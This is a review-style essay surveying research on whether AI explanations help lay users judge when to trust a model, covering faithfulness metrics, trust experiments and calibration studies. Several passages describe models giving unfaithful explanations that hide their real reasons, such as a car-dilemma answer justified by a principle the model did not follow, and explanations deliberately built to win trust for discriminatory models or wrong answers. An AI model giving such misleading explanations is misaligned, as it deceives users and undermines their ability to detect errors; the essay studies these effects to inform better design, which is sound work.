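Other evidence is more favourable to language models' explanations of their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model says whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer then predicts the model's answer for a second patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. The observer makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.

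The researchers calculate what share of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the observer's accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, the gain is 5/25, or 20%. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases involving health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers, with gains from 11% to 37%. However, 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers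 swapped the men and women.

The explanations seem to contain some information about the model that other models lack. A model's explanation of its own answer helped observers predict its next answer more than a different model's explanation did, even when the other model was stronger. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain, so most of the benefit was available from a model with no access to the first one's internal workings. Different models may often reason alike, so that any sensible explanation of an answer helps observers predict the next one.

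*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which questions whether self-explanations reflect real introspection, argues that tests of faithfulness overlook randomness. A model can give different answers to the same question, and no explanation could predict all of them. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect for two models. Randomness would have limited even a perfect observer to gains of 78% and 91%, but the actual gains were about 35%, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

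One argument against explaining opaque models is that detailed explanations are too complex for users, while simple ones are not faithful, which Afroogh and colleagues call a paradox. The self-explanations in this study were readable and still somewhat informative, which suggests a trade-off more than a strict choice. But the observers were language models, so the study doesn't show that lay users could extract the same information. It also measured whether observers could predict a model's answers, not whether they could tell which were right.

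### Accurate imitations with different reasons

An explanation can predict a model's outputs almost perfectly and still hide how the model reaches them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, demonstrated this with a model that predicts whether defendants will flee or commit another crime if released on bail. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant such a model should and shouldn't use. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

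The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two facts that students most wanted included. It was right 83% of the time. They explained it with simpler sets of rules that imitated its outputs. One set left out race and gender and included the two preferred facts, yet its fidelity, or rate of agreement with the model, was 98.2%.

High fidelity was possible because facts about people are correlated. Suppose a model uses race, and race matches neighbourhood perfectly in the data. A rule that uses only neighbourhood can then reproduce the model's output in every case, so its fidelity is 100% even though it misstates which fact the model uses.

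Forty-one of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model itself said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw rules that included the preferred facts but not race or gender. When the rules included race and gender along with the preferred facts, only 10% said yes.

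The groups had only about ten people each, but the differences in trust between them are very large. The model was the same for every group, so its properties can't have caused these differences. The students were familiar with bail decisions, which is why Lakkaraju and Bastani call them domain experts. They applied their knowledge correctly to the rules they were shown, but those rules misrepresented the model, so knowing more about the task would not have exposed the problem.

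Letting people ask questions may help. In a follow-up, six students could request different explanations, including how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. A company could still truthfully publish the 98.2% figure beside the misleading rules, and most readers would probably take it as a sign that the rules were the model's real reasons.

### Faithful explanations of wrong answers

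Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help a user recognise an error. Suppose a skin model's only rule is to report melanoma when a mole is dark and more than 6 millimetres wide. It reports melanoma for 100 moles, of which 70 are melanomas and 30 are harmless. The faithful explanation for each report is that the mole is dark and more than 6 millimetres wide. A user who read it could predict what the model would report for the next mole. But the explanation is the same whether a report is right or wrong, so the probability that a report is right stays at 70%.

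Chen and colleagues also conclude from their theorem that an explanation's faithfulness to the model is not enough to help people recognise the model's errors. An unfaithful explanation can still help, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat map, which looked different when the model was wrong.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) scored how faithfully several methods identified the parts of the input that influenced real models' answers to questions about images, and reported right and wrong answers separately. In one set of results, the best method scored 0.466 for right answers and 0.442 for wrong ones, on a scale where higher is better. Its explanations were almost as faithful when the model was wrong. A developer investigating mistakes would want this, but it means that a faithfulness score does not indicate whether an answer is right.

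A faithful explanation can expose an error if the model's reasons for its wrong answers are recognisably different, as when it relies on the bathroom tiles. It can also help a user who has information that the model lacks. Hullman and colleagues allow for this in their framework. Their example is a doctor who can observe things about a patient that are missing from the model's data. Similarly, the person with the mole may know that it has grown since the summer. If the app gave a low score and accurately listed colour and width as its only reasons, they could see that the score didn't account for the growth, and make an appointment. They would lose that warning if the app gave a plausible but false explanation that mentioned the mole's "stable appearance".

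## Experiments with lay users and explained classifiers

An explanation that looks different when the model is wrong helps only if people notice the difference and trust the model less. Some researchers check this by changing the model and measuring whether trust changes with it, which is the test of warranted trust described earlier. Others change only the explanation. Any trust people gain is then unwarranted, because the model has not improved.

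### Early experiments

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to look for offensive tweets on behalf of a company with a teenage audience. Participants first labelled 15 tweets alone. They then saw the same tweets again, described to them as "very similar" ones, with labels from a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories). Each of the 286 people in the final sample saw one of three classifiers, which were right about 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. The researchers made the worst classifier by training the best one on reversed labels.

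Some participants also saw four highlighted words in each tweet. The highlights were either faithful, marking words that had strongly influenced the classifier, or random. These are the average trust scores from a 19-item questionnaire, where a higher score means more trust:

| | 97% accurate | 76% accurate | 3% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful highlights | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Random highlights | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
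| No highlights | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Trust depended much more on accuracy than on the explanation. Highlights did not raise reported trust in any of the classifiers, and random highlights clearly lowered it for the 76% classifier. Participants distrusted the worst classifier regardless of the explanation. They also rated it less predictable than the best one, although it always gave the opposite answer to the best one and so was exactly as predictable. Anyone who noticed this could have reversed its labels and been right 97% of the time.

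Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people changed a correct label to match a wrong one from the classifier. With the 97%-accurate classifier, people did this at 36% of opportunities when they saw faithful highlights, 17% when they saw random ones and 6% when they saw none. But that classifier made only about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had very few chances to be misled. The researchers call their behavioural results ambiguous.

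In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas had 1,058 people guess ages from photographs of faces, a task that both people and models do only moderately well. In the main comparison, everyone who had help saw the same model's guesses, and only the heat map varied. One group saw the model's real map, made with Integrated Gradients, which mostly highlighted eyes and wrinkles. Another saw maps from a faulty model that had learned to use the brightness of the background. A third saw random blobs near the edge of the picture.

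People working alone were wrong by 10.0 years on average. With the model's guess, their error fell to 8.4 years. Adding the real map brought it to 8.0, the faulty model's map to 8.5 and the random map to 8.7, but these differences could be due to chance. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's. The faulty and random maps did not significantly lower trust, even when the model's guess was poor. Participants rated how easy the explanations were to understand and how reasonable they seemed, giving the real maps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71.

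One participant wrote that the AI "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but that the ages sounded mostly correct, "so i sort of went with it". This turned out to be sensible because the map had nothing to do with the model, but the participant didn't know that. If the map had been real, it would have meant that the model was estimating people's ages from the wall behind them.

The experiment also doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Within its margin of error, random maps could have moved people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's, which the researchers acknowledge would be sizable.

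### True information that misleads

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether accurate information could make people trust a plainly discriminatory model. They take the term "trust junk" from earlier work and use it to mean explanatory material that increases trust but has no meaningful connection to the model or its data.

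The model predicted whether candidates would pass the bar exam, the qualifying exam for American lawyers. The data covered 20,000 people who took the exam in the 1990s. The model's only rule was to predict that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. The two sets of predictions differ only for Black men, so most of the Black men must have passed.

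The researchers recruited 83 participants online and asked each to judge whether eight candidates would pass. All participants saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. Of the participants, 28 saw only this information, and another 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw the accuracy statistics too, along with charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's and short profiles of three similar candidates.

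Correll and colleagues showed only true information, but they chose it to mislead. The charts covered every feature in the data, which implied that the model used them all. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results, because the model's predictions would have shown every Black man failing. The researchers left out anything that would have revealed the rule, such as a score for how much each feature mattered. They also gave the accuracy figure without the 94.8% that would have given it context.

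Participants with the fullest display agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their over-reliance was also higher, at 89.3% compared with 75.3%. They gave the model an average trust rating of 25.3, compared with 16.8 from people who saw the basic display, and were more satisfied with the explanation.

The results on fairness were more mixed. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the model's racial fairness at 3.9 with the basic display and 4.8 with either fuller display. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people with the basic display raised problems with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. Only three of the 83 participants identified part of the rule, and nobody identified all of it. One participant wrote that the model was fair "in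 that it has no racial or gender bias".

The model was the same for everyone, so none of the extra trust was warranted. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because each group had fewer than 30 people. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because someone who ignored the model and passed every candidate would have agreed with it about everyone except the Black men.

The experiment also shows what a display can do when someone designs it to mislead, not what a typical display does. A list of the features the model used would have exposed the deception. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment, most law students rejected a bail model when they could see that it used race and gender. Still, a company could produce something like the fullest display without intending to mislead, since an accuracy figure, charts of the user's own data and a few similar cases are all reasonable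 things to show.

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of a system that made random predictions and so had no reasons to explain. The system, SAL3, predicted whether a person was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day and whether water was safe to drink. The researchers picked 12 cases so that exactly half of the predictions were right. Each of the 162 participants made their own prediction in eight cases, saw SAL3's prediction and could then change their answer. One group also saw an explanation each time.

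A program built these explanations from real data. One explanation was that SAL3 predicted a low risk of stroke because 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk. If fewer than 60% of similar cases supported the prediction, the program gave a counterfactual explanation instead.

SAL3 was no more accurate than a coin toss, so participants had no good reason to switch to its answers. Yet when they initially disagreed with it, explanations roughly doubled the odds that they would switch. This estimate is imprecise, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.04 (almost no effect) to 4.56. Among people with no confidence in their own answer, about 87% switched with an explanation and 71% without one. Among confident people, the figures were about 14% and 10%. Those who saw explanations also reported more trust in SAL3 and more confidence in their final answers.

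The type of explanation did give a weak clue about whether SAL3 was right. Across the 12 cases, four of the six right predictions came with the statistic about similar cases, and four of the six wrong ones came with a counterfactual. By the formula given earlier, seeing the statistic should have doubled the odds that SAL3 was right, from 1:1 to 2:1. Participants could have used this clue only if they knew how the program chose between the two formats. Without that knowledge, a counterfactual looks like another reason to believe the prediction.

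### Wrong outputs that people could check

SAL3's users had little chance of telling when it was wrong, but participants in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026) had a much better chance of spotting the AI's errors. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. Three of the scores were accurate, judged against ratings from graduate students in organisational psychology, and the other three were 40% too low.

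Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the chart was wrong in the same direction. In one chart, an applicant's final grade counted strongly against them, although the CV showed that it was above average. The researchers expected people to notice such contradictions and become more suspicious of the score.

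Participants trusted accurate scores more than inaccurate ones, with average trust of 2.97 and 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their own ratings differed from the system's by an average of 14.7 points when the system was accurate and 26.9 when it was not. They trusted the inaccurate scores less, largely because those scores were not what they had expected after reading the CV.

People who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who did not, and they found those scores no more surprising. For accurate scores, the explanations made no significant difference. Participants who saw explanations also felt that they understood the system better.

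This harmful effect was small, and Hunsicker and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis after the effect they predicted did not appear. About 40% of the participants had experience selecting job applicants, so not all of them were lay users. But the explanations had a very good chance to expose the errors, because the scores were far too low, the charts were visibly wrong and the CV that contradicted them was on the same page.

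People probably distrusted the worst classifier in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment for a similar reason. Anyone who reads English well can see that a friendly tweet is not offensive. In both experiments, people corrected their trust by checking the outputs themselves, without help from the explanations. The person with the mole can't do this, because a wrong melanoma score doesn't look wrong to them.

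### Explanations that exposed an unfair model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favourable to explanations. Across several online experiments, 818 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, saw a model recommend whether to approve loans. The model used each applicant's age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test set, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants saw seven cases, including a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different recommendations.

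The first experiment tested six ways of displaying explanations of this model on 438 participants. Participants understood the model best with LIME, which tries slightly altered versions of an input and fits a simple formula to the results. Its display includes bars showing how strongly each feature counted for or against the loan. Two other displays left people to infer how much each feature mattered: ceteris-paribus profiles, which plot how the prediction would change if one feature changed, and Anchors, which gives if-then rules.

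| | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The two displays that people understood least led to the most trust. Across all six displays, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less, apparently because they noticed its bias, although the correlation was modest (−0.28). Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 0.63 points of trust for each point of comprehension. After Kaufman and colleagues accounted for perceived bias, comprehension was not significantly associated with trust.

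People should trust an unfair model less when they understand it. To see whether they would also trust a fairer model more, the researchers trained one to approve similar shares of men and women and of older and younger people. Participants who saw this model trusted it 0.44 standard deviations more than other participants trusted the unfair one. If scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the fairer model's group would report more trust than a random person from the other group about 62% of the time. At least on average, participants' trust therefore met the test for warranted trust.

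However, people trusted the fairer model more, although it was slightly less accurate than the unfair one, at 79.0% against 81.4%. They did so even though the questionnaire measured trust partly by asking whether the model was accurate. In the language of contracts, their trust in the model's fairness was at least partly warranted, but the experiment provides no evidence that explanations helped them judge its accuracy.

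The participants also already had the knowledge to spot the fault. Almost everyone knows that a lender shouldn't prefer men, so a bar showing that "male" counted in favour of a loan was enough to expose it.

It is also unclear how much of the change in trust came from the explanations. Participants could see the recommendations too, including those for the man and woman who differed only in sex. The comparison between the fair and unfair models had no group that saw recommendations without explanations, so some participants might have noticed the bias from the recommendations alone.

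Another experiment kept the unfair model and changed only the display. One version had extra graphs that appeared when people moved the mouse over a feature, and the other was as simple as possible. People who saw the busier version perceived less bias and trusted the model about 0.20 standard deviations more, although they understood it almost equally well. That is nearly half the gain in trust from making the model fairer. A designer who tested both versions and kept the one that users trusted more would have chosen the one that made the model's bias less apparent to them.

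The participants' own interests affected their trust more than any of these changes did. Their trust in the model was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one.

Kaufman and colleagues' results do show explanations working. Clearer displays helped lay people notice a serious fault, and their trust fell as a result, but it was a fault they already knew how to recognise.

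### Explanations that helped people follow the better model

de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, found some of the best evidence that explanations can help lay users respond to accuracy. In their experiment, 211 people played a game in which they decided which mushrooms to eat, with recommendations from an AI system. Each person played twice, with 12 mushrooms each time. The system's accuracy was 96% in one game and 60% in the other. One group saw no explanations, another saw LIME explanations and a third saw counterfactual explanations. After every choice, players found out whether it had been a good one.

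This is how often they followed the recommendations:

| | 96% accurate | 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 84% | 84% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 84% | 81% |
| LIME explanation | 93% | 75% |

People who saw no explanations followed the two systems equally often, although they reported trusting the worse one less. People who saw LIME explanations followed the better system more often, and the worse system less often, than the other groups did. Counterfactual explanations made no significant difference.

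Participants' reported trust did not match their behavior. Those who saw LIME explanations reported more trust in both systems than the other groups did, by similar amounts, but they followed the 60% system less than the other groups. A researcher who had used only questionnaires would have concluded that the explanations increased trust in a bad model.

De Brito Duarte and colleagues suggest that the LIME display also showed people how uncertain each recommendation was. This may have been the useful part, rather than the list of features. LIME's usual display includes the probability that the model assigns to each answer, which a player could use without knowing anything about mushrooms.

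The overall rate at which people followed recommendations also doesn't show whether they rejected the wrong ones. If people reject a quarter of the recommendations from a system that is right 60% of the time, and do so at random, most of the ones they reject will be right. With two possible answers, they would then be right 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55% of the time, compared with 60% if they followed every recommendation. The lower figure for LIME is good news only if people rejected mostly wrong recommendations, or if they avoided enough poisonous mushrooms to make up for the edible ones they missed.

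The experiment also varied the stakes. In some games, a second poisonous mushroom would kill the player's character, while in others, players were told only that they would fall ill after three. Players followed the system about equally often in both versions, although they should be more cautious about accepting a recommendation when a mistake is more harmful. When the system was poor, however, players facing higher stakes reported less trust in it and were less willing to let it decide for them.

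### Explanations and decision quality across many studies

Individual experiments differ so much in their tasks, models and displays that it is hard to know which to generalise from. Meta-analysis can help by statistically combining the results of many studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. These results measure how well people performed, not how much they trusted the AI.

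On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. The researchers suggest that the field may wish to focus less on explanations and more on factors that did matter.

One of those factors was whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination outperformed people by 0.46 standard deviations when they were the better of the two, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in an experiment that used the same design for each. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the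 time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%.

The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, lay users are at a disadvantage, because they usually turn to AI for tasks they can't do well themselves. In the hotel example, people would have done better to accept every output.

The finding on explanations is weaker than it may sound. It comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may also differ in other ways, which can hide an effect that a controlled experiment would detect. The comparison also groups all kinds of explanation together, so if an explanation that lets people check an answer helps and a heat map that highlights every mole does harm, the average could be close to zero. The researchers suspect that the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies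 to test this.

In a later analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found that people gained significantly more from AI when it provided an explanation, which the earlier analysis had not found. They used AI agents to find studies, read them and extract their results, and plan to keep updating the analysis as new studies appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all about generative AI. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

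The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so some could appear to matter by chance, and they warn that the associations may not be causal. The AI agents may also have misread some studies. A second AI system found no errors in the statistics it checked, but the sample covered only 30 of the 420 papers.

Even if explanations did cause the larger gains, people may not have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 80%. If the person uses the AI's answer in a random half of cases, they will be right 70% of the time. If explanations lead them to use it in a random 80% of cases, they will be right 76% of the time, but only because they follow the better source more often. If the AI system were right 40% of the time, the same increase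 in use would lower their accuracy from 50% to 44%.

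## Experiments with lay users and language models

Unlike the classifiers in the experiments so far, a chatbot writes its own explanation, usually as an argument for its answer. The text is in ordinary language, so a lay user can notice contradictions in it or compare it with another source, which is much harder with a heat map.

Users may mistake a language model's argument for its answer for a record of how it reached that answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its replies described somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers.

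Five experiments have measured how text from language models affects people's trust. Longer text, an authoritative style and the mere presence of reasons tended to make people accept answers whether they were right or wrong. Accurate sources, visible contradictions and wording that matched the model's own confidence did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### The model's confidence and the user's

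A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, so researchers can see what probability it gave to its chosen answer. This probability, called the model's confidence, roughly indicates whether the answer is right, but chat interfaces don't usually show it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate how likely its answer was to be right, and compared these estimates with the model's confidence.

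The 301 participants lived in the United States, and most had no expertise in the subjects of the questions. Each participant saw 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each was right. Some judged GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and others judged GPT-4o mini's short trivia answers. Newer models have since replaced all three.

In the first experiment, 122 of the participants saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. Steyvers and colleagues measured how far confidence was from accuracy with the expected calibration error. They sorted the answers into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

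error = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin) × |average confidence − share right|.

Suppose someone gives half of the answers a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 60% chance, and 60% of each half are right. Their error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

For all three models, people's error was much larger than the model's, a difference the researchers call the calibration gap. On the exam questions, the gap came mostly from overconfidence. An earlier version of the paper, *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (2024), reports that people on average gave GPT-3.5's answers a 77% chance of being right, when 55% were, and PaLM 2's answers a 75% chance, when 50% were.

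The questions may have exaggerated this overconfidence. The researchers chose them to cover a wide range of model confidence, which probably made the models wrong more often than usual. Even participants who knew how accurate chatbots normally are, and expected the same here, would have overestimated how often these answers were right.

That objection doesn't apply to the discrimination gap, which concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. This is how often the right one had the higher confidence, where 50% would be no better than guessing:

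| | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal numbers were useful for detecting errors, but most of that information did not reach people through the explanations they read. In UC Irvine (2025), a university news item about the published study, Steyvers describes "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

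### Length and expressions of doubt

The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of each answer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence of about nine words such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

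Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. People rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the single sentence. The researchers' analysis suggests there was no real difference between these figures.

Expressions of doubt strongly affected people's confidence in an answer, which was lowest when the answer came with "not sure" and highest when it came with "sure". Each question in the experiment appeared with every style, so the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence.

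Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the judgements in which the two happened to match. For example, they kept a "not sure" explanation only if the model's confidence was low. In these judgements, both gaps were narrower for all three models than with the default explanations. No participant used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence, so participants couldn't learn from experience that the hedges were reliable. With experience, the effect might grow, or people might start to ignore the hedges.

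Matched wording did not improve participants' own answers. After judging the model's answer to each exam question, participants chose their own, and 82% of the time they chose the same one as the model. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who learn that one of four options is doubtful still don't know which of the other three is correct. The same warning would be more useful to the person with the mole, who could make an appointment with a doctor.

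### Reasons and sources

After their study of 16 ChatGPT users, Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population. They had help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Both tools used GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

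Theta was right on half of the questions, and participants never found out which half. Its replies contained only an answer, an answer with an explanation, an answer with three links to sources, or all of these. This is how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
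| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations alone raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. The paper does not report a significant difference between these two increases. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, as a good cue should. When replies already had sources, adding an explanation undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

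When Theta gave only an answer, people followed it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. These questions are useful for studying over-reliance, but they make people look worse at judging answers than they would be on ordinary questions.

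The best design depends on how accurate the system is. Theta was right half the time, and participants answered correctly 47.7% of the time with explanations alone and 52.6% with sources alone. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would answer correctly 72.1% of the time with explanations (0.9 × 78.2% + 0.1 × 17.2%) and 69.2% with sources. Explanations would lead to higher accuracy only because they make people accept more answers from a system that is usually right.

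Explanations also made participants less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave only an answer, they wanted to ask one 71% of the time if the answer was right and 65% if it was wrong. With an explanation, both figures fell to 28%. With sources but no explanation, they wanted to follow up more often on wrong answers (47%) than on right ones (34%).

Of the 308 people, 189 didn't click on a single source link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked still followed the wrong answer 63% of the time. Clicking was voluntary, so the people who did it may have been more careful anyway.

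These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues point out that chatbots sometimes invent sources or cite ones that don't support their statements. Such links might do harm, since some participants wrote that sources made the answers seem more credible, and a fake link looks much the same as a real one to someone who doesn't open it.

### Contradictions and missing steps

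Some of Theta's explanations gave the reader a reason to doubt the answer. In one, Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer in this way, and none of the 12 for right answers did.

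People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still did so 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers did not insert the contradictions deliberately, so some of the difference could come from the three questions where they occurred.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a language model's reasoning. They took 400 social situations, each with a picture and a short text, and had GPT-4V, which newer models have since replaced, reason step by step about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. After checking that the reasoning had no errors, they left some of it unchanged and edited the rest. Each edit omitted an important step, made the reasoning contradict itself, or added a detail that was not in the picture or text.

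Each of 800 online workers read one piece of reasoning and its verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements:

| Planted error | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
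| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants noticed most contradictions and invented details, and those errors lowered their trust. They missed about 60% of omissions. The researchers asked directly about errors, so people reading a chatbot's reply at home might well notice fewer errors of every kind.

Contradictions and invented details appear on the page, but to notice an omission, readers have to think of what should have been there. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may also assume a missing step was too obvious to mention and fill it in themselves. Some of the omitted steps may really have been obvious, in which case readers were reasonable to ignore the gap.

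Omissions are hard for AI models to spot too. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Omissions were also the most common error in the models' own written reasoning, so readers may most often encounter the type of error they are least likely to notice.

Lay users sometimes cannot detect a step missing from an explanation. Suppose a chatbot writes that a mole is probably harmless because it is round and evenly coloured. A dermatologist would notice that the reply ignores whether the mole has grown, but someone who doesn't know that growth matters would find nothing wrong, because both reasons given are true and relevant.

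In Park and colleagues' experiment, trust was much more closely related to agreement than to the quality of the reasoning. Trust had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement and −0.45 with reporting an error. When the reasoning was flawed, people who missed the error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for reasoning without errors, while people who reported an error gave an average of 1.99.

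Park and colleagues see agreement with the verdict as the main influence on trust, but their experiment can't show whether agreement affected trust or the reverse. A person who dislikes a verdict may look harder for mistakes, or may dislike it because they found one. The trust question also came straight after the agreement question and used the same seven-point scale, which could have made the answers more alike.

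If agreement does drive trust, trust will be only as reliable as the user's own opinion. That may be enough when people can judge the answer themselves, as they could with the job applicants in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment. It would be dangerous for someone who hopes their mole is harmless, because they would be more likely to trust an AI that agreed.

The tone of the reasoning affected how carefully people read it. When it used words such as "clearly" and "definitely", 40.5% of readers reported an error, compared with 47.0% for the original wording and 50.4% for words such as "might" and "perhaps". Agreement and trust did not change significantly. The expressions of doubt that Steyvers and colleagues tested may have affected confidence more because they applied directly to the answer. A "perhaps" in the middle of an argument is easier to miss than an opening sentence such as "I am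 not sure".

### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

A company or an attacker could deliberately write explanations that make people trust wrong answers. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested this in *When AI Persuades* with 205 people from a US university and an online work platform. Each person judged 40 answers to exam questions, 30 of them wrong. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that newer ones have since overtaken, wrote an explanation for each answer. The researchers varied the explanations' style of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and removed those that seemed least trustworthy.

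One example was an explanation supporting the false claim that the epiglottis moves upward during swallowing to keep food out of the airway, when it actually folds down. The explanation compared the epiglottis to "a smart lid" and cited a well-known physiology textbook by title, authors and ISBN.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and then chose the main reason for their rating. They chose the explanation about 65% of the time, both when the answer was right and when it was wrong. In those cases, average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants chose their own knowledge instead, average trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

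The small gap between 4.59 and 4.53 slightly overstates how gullible people were, because it leaves out many of the cases in which they recognised a right or wrong answer from their own knowledge. Across all the answers, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones, which is still a small difference on a seven-point scale.

How well people did depended heavily on the question. These are some of the average trust ratings:

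| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Hard questions | 4.53 | 4.73 |
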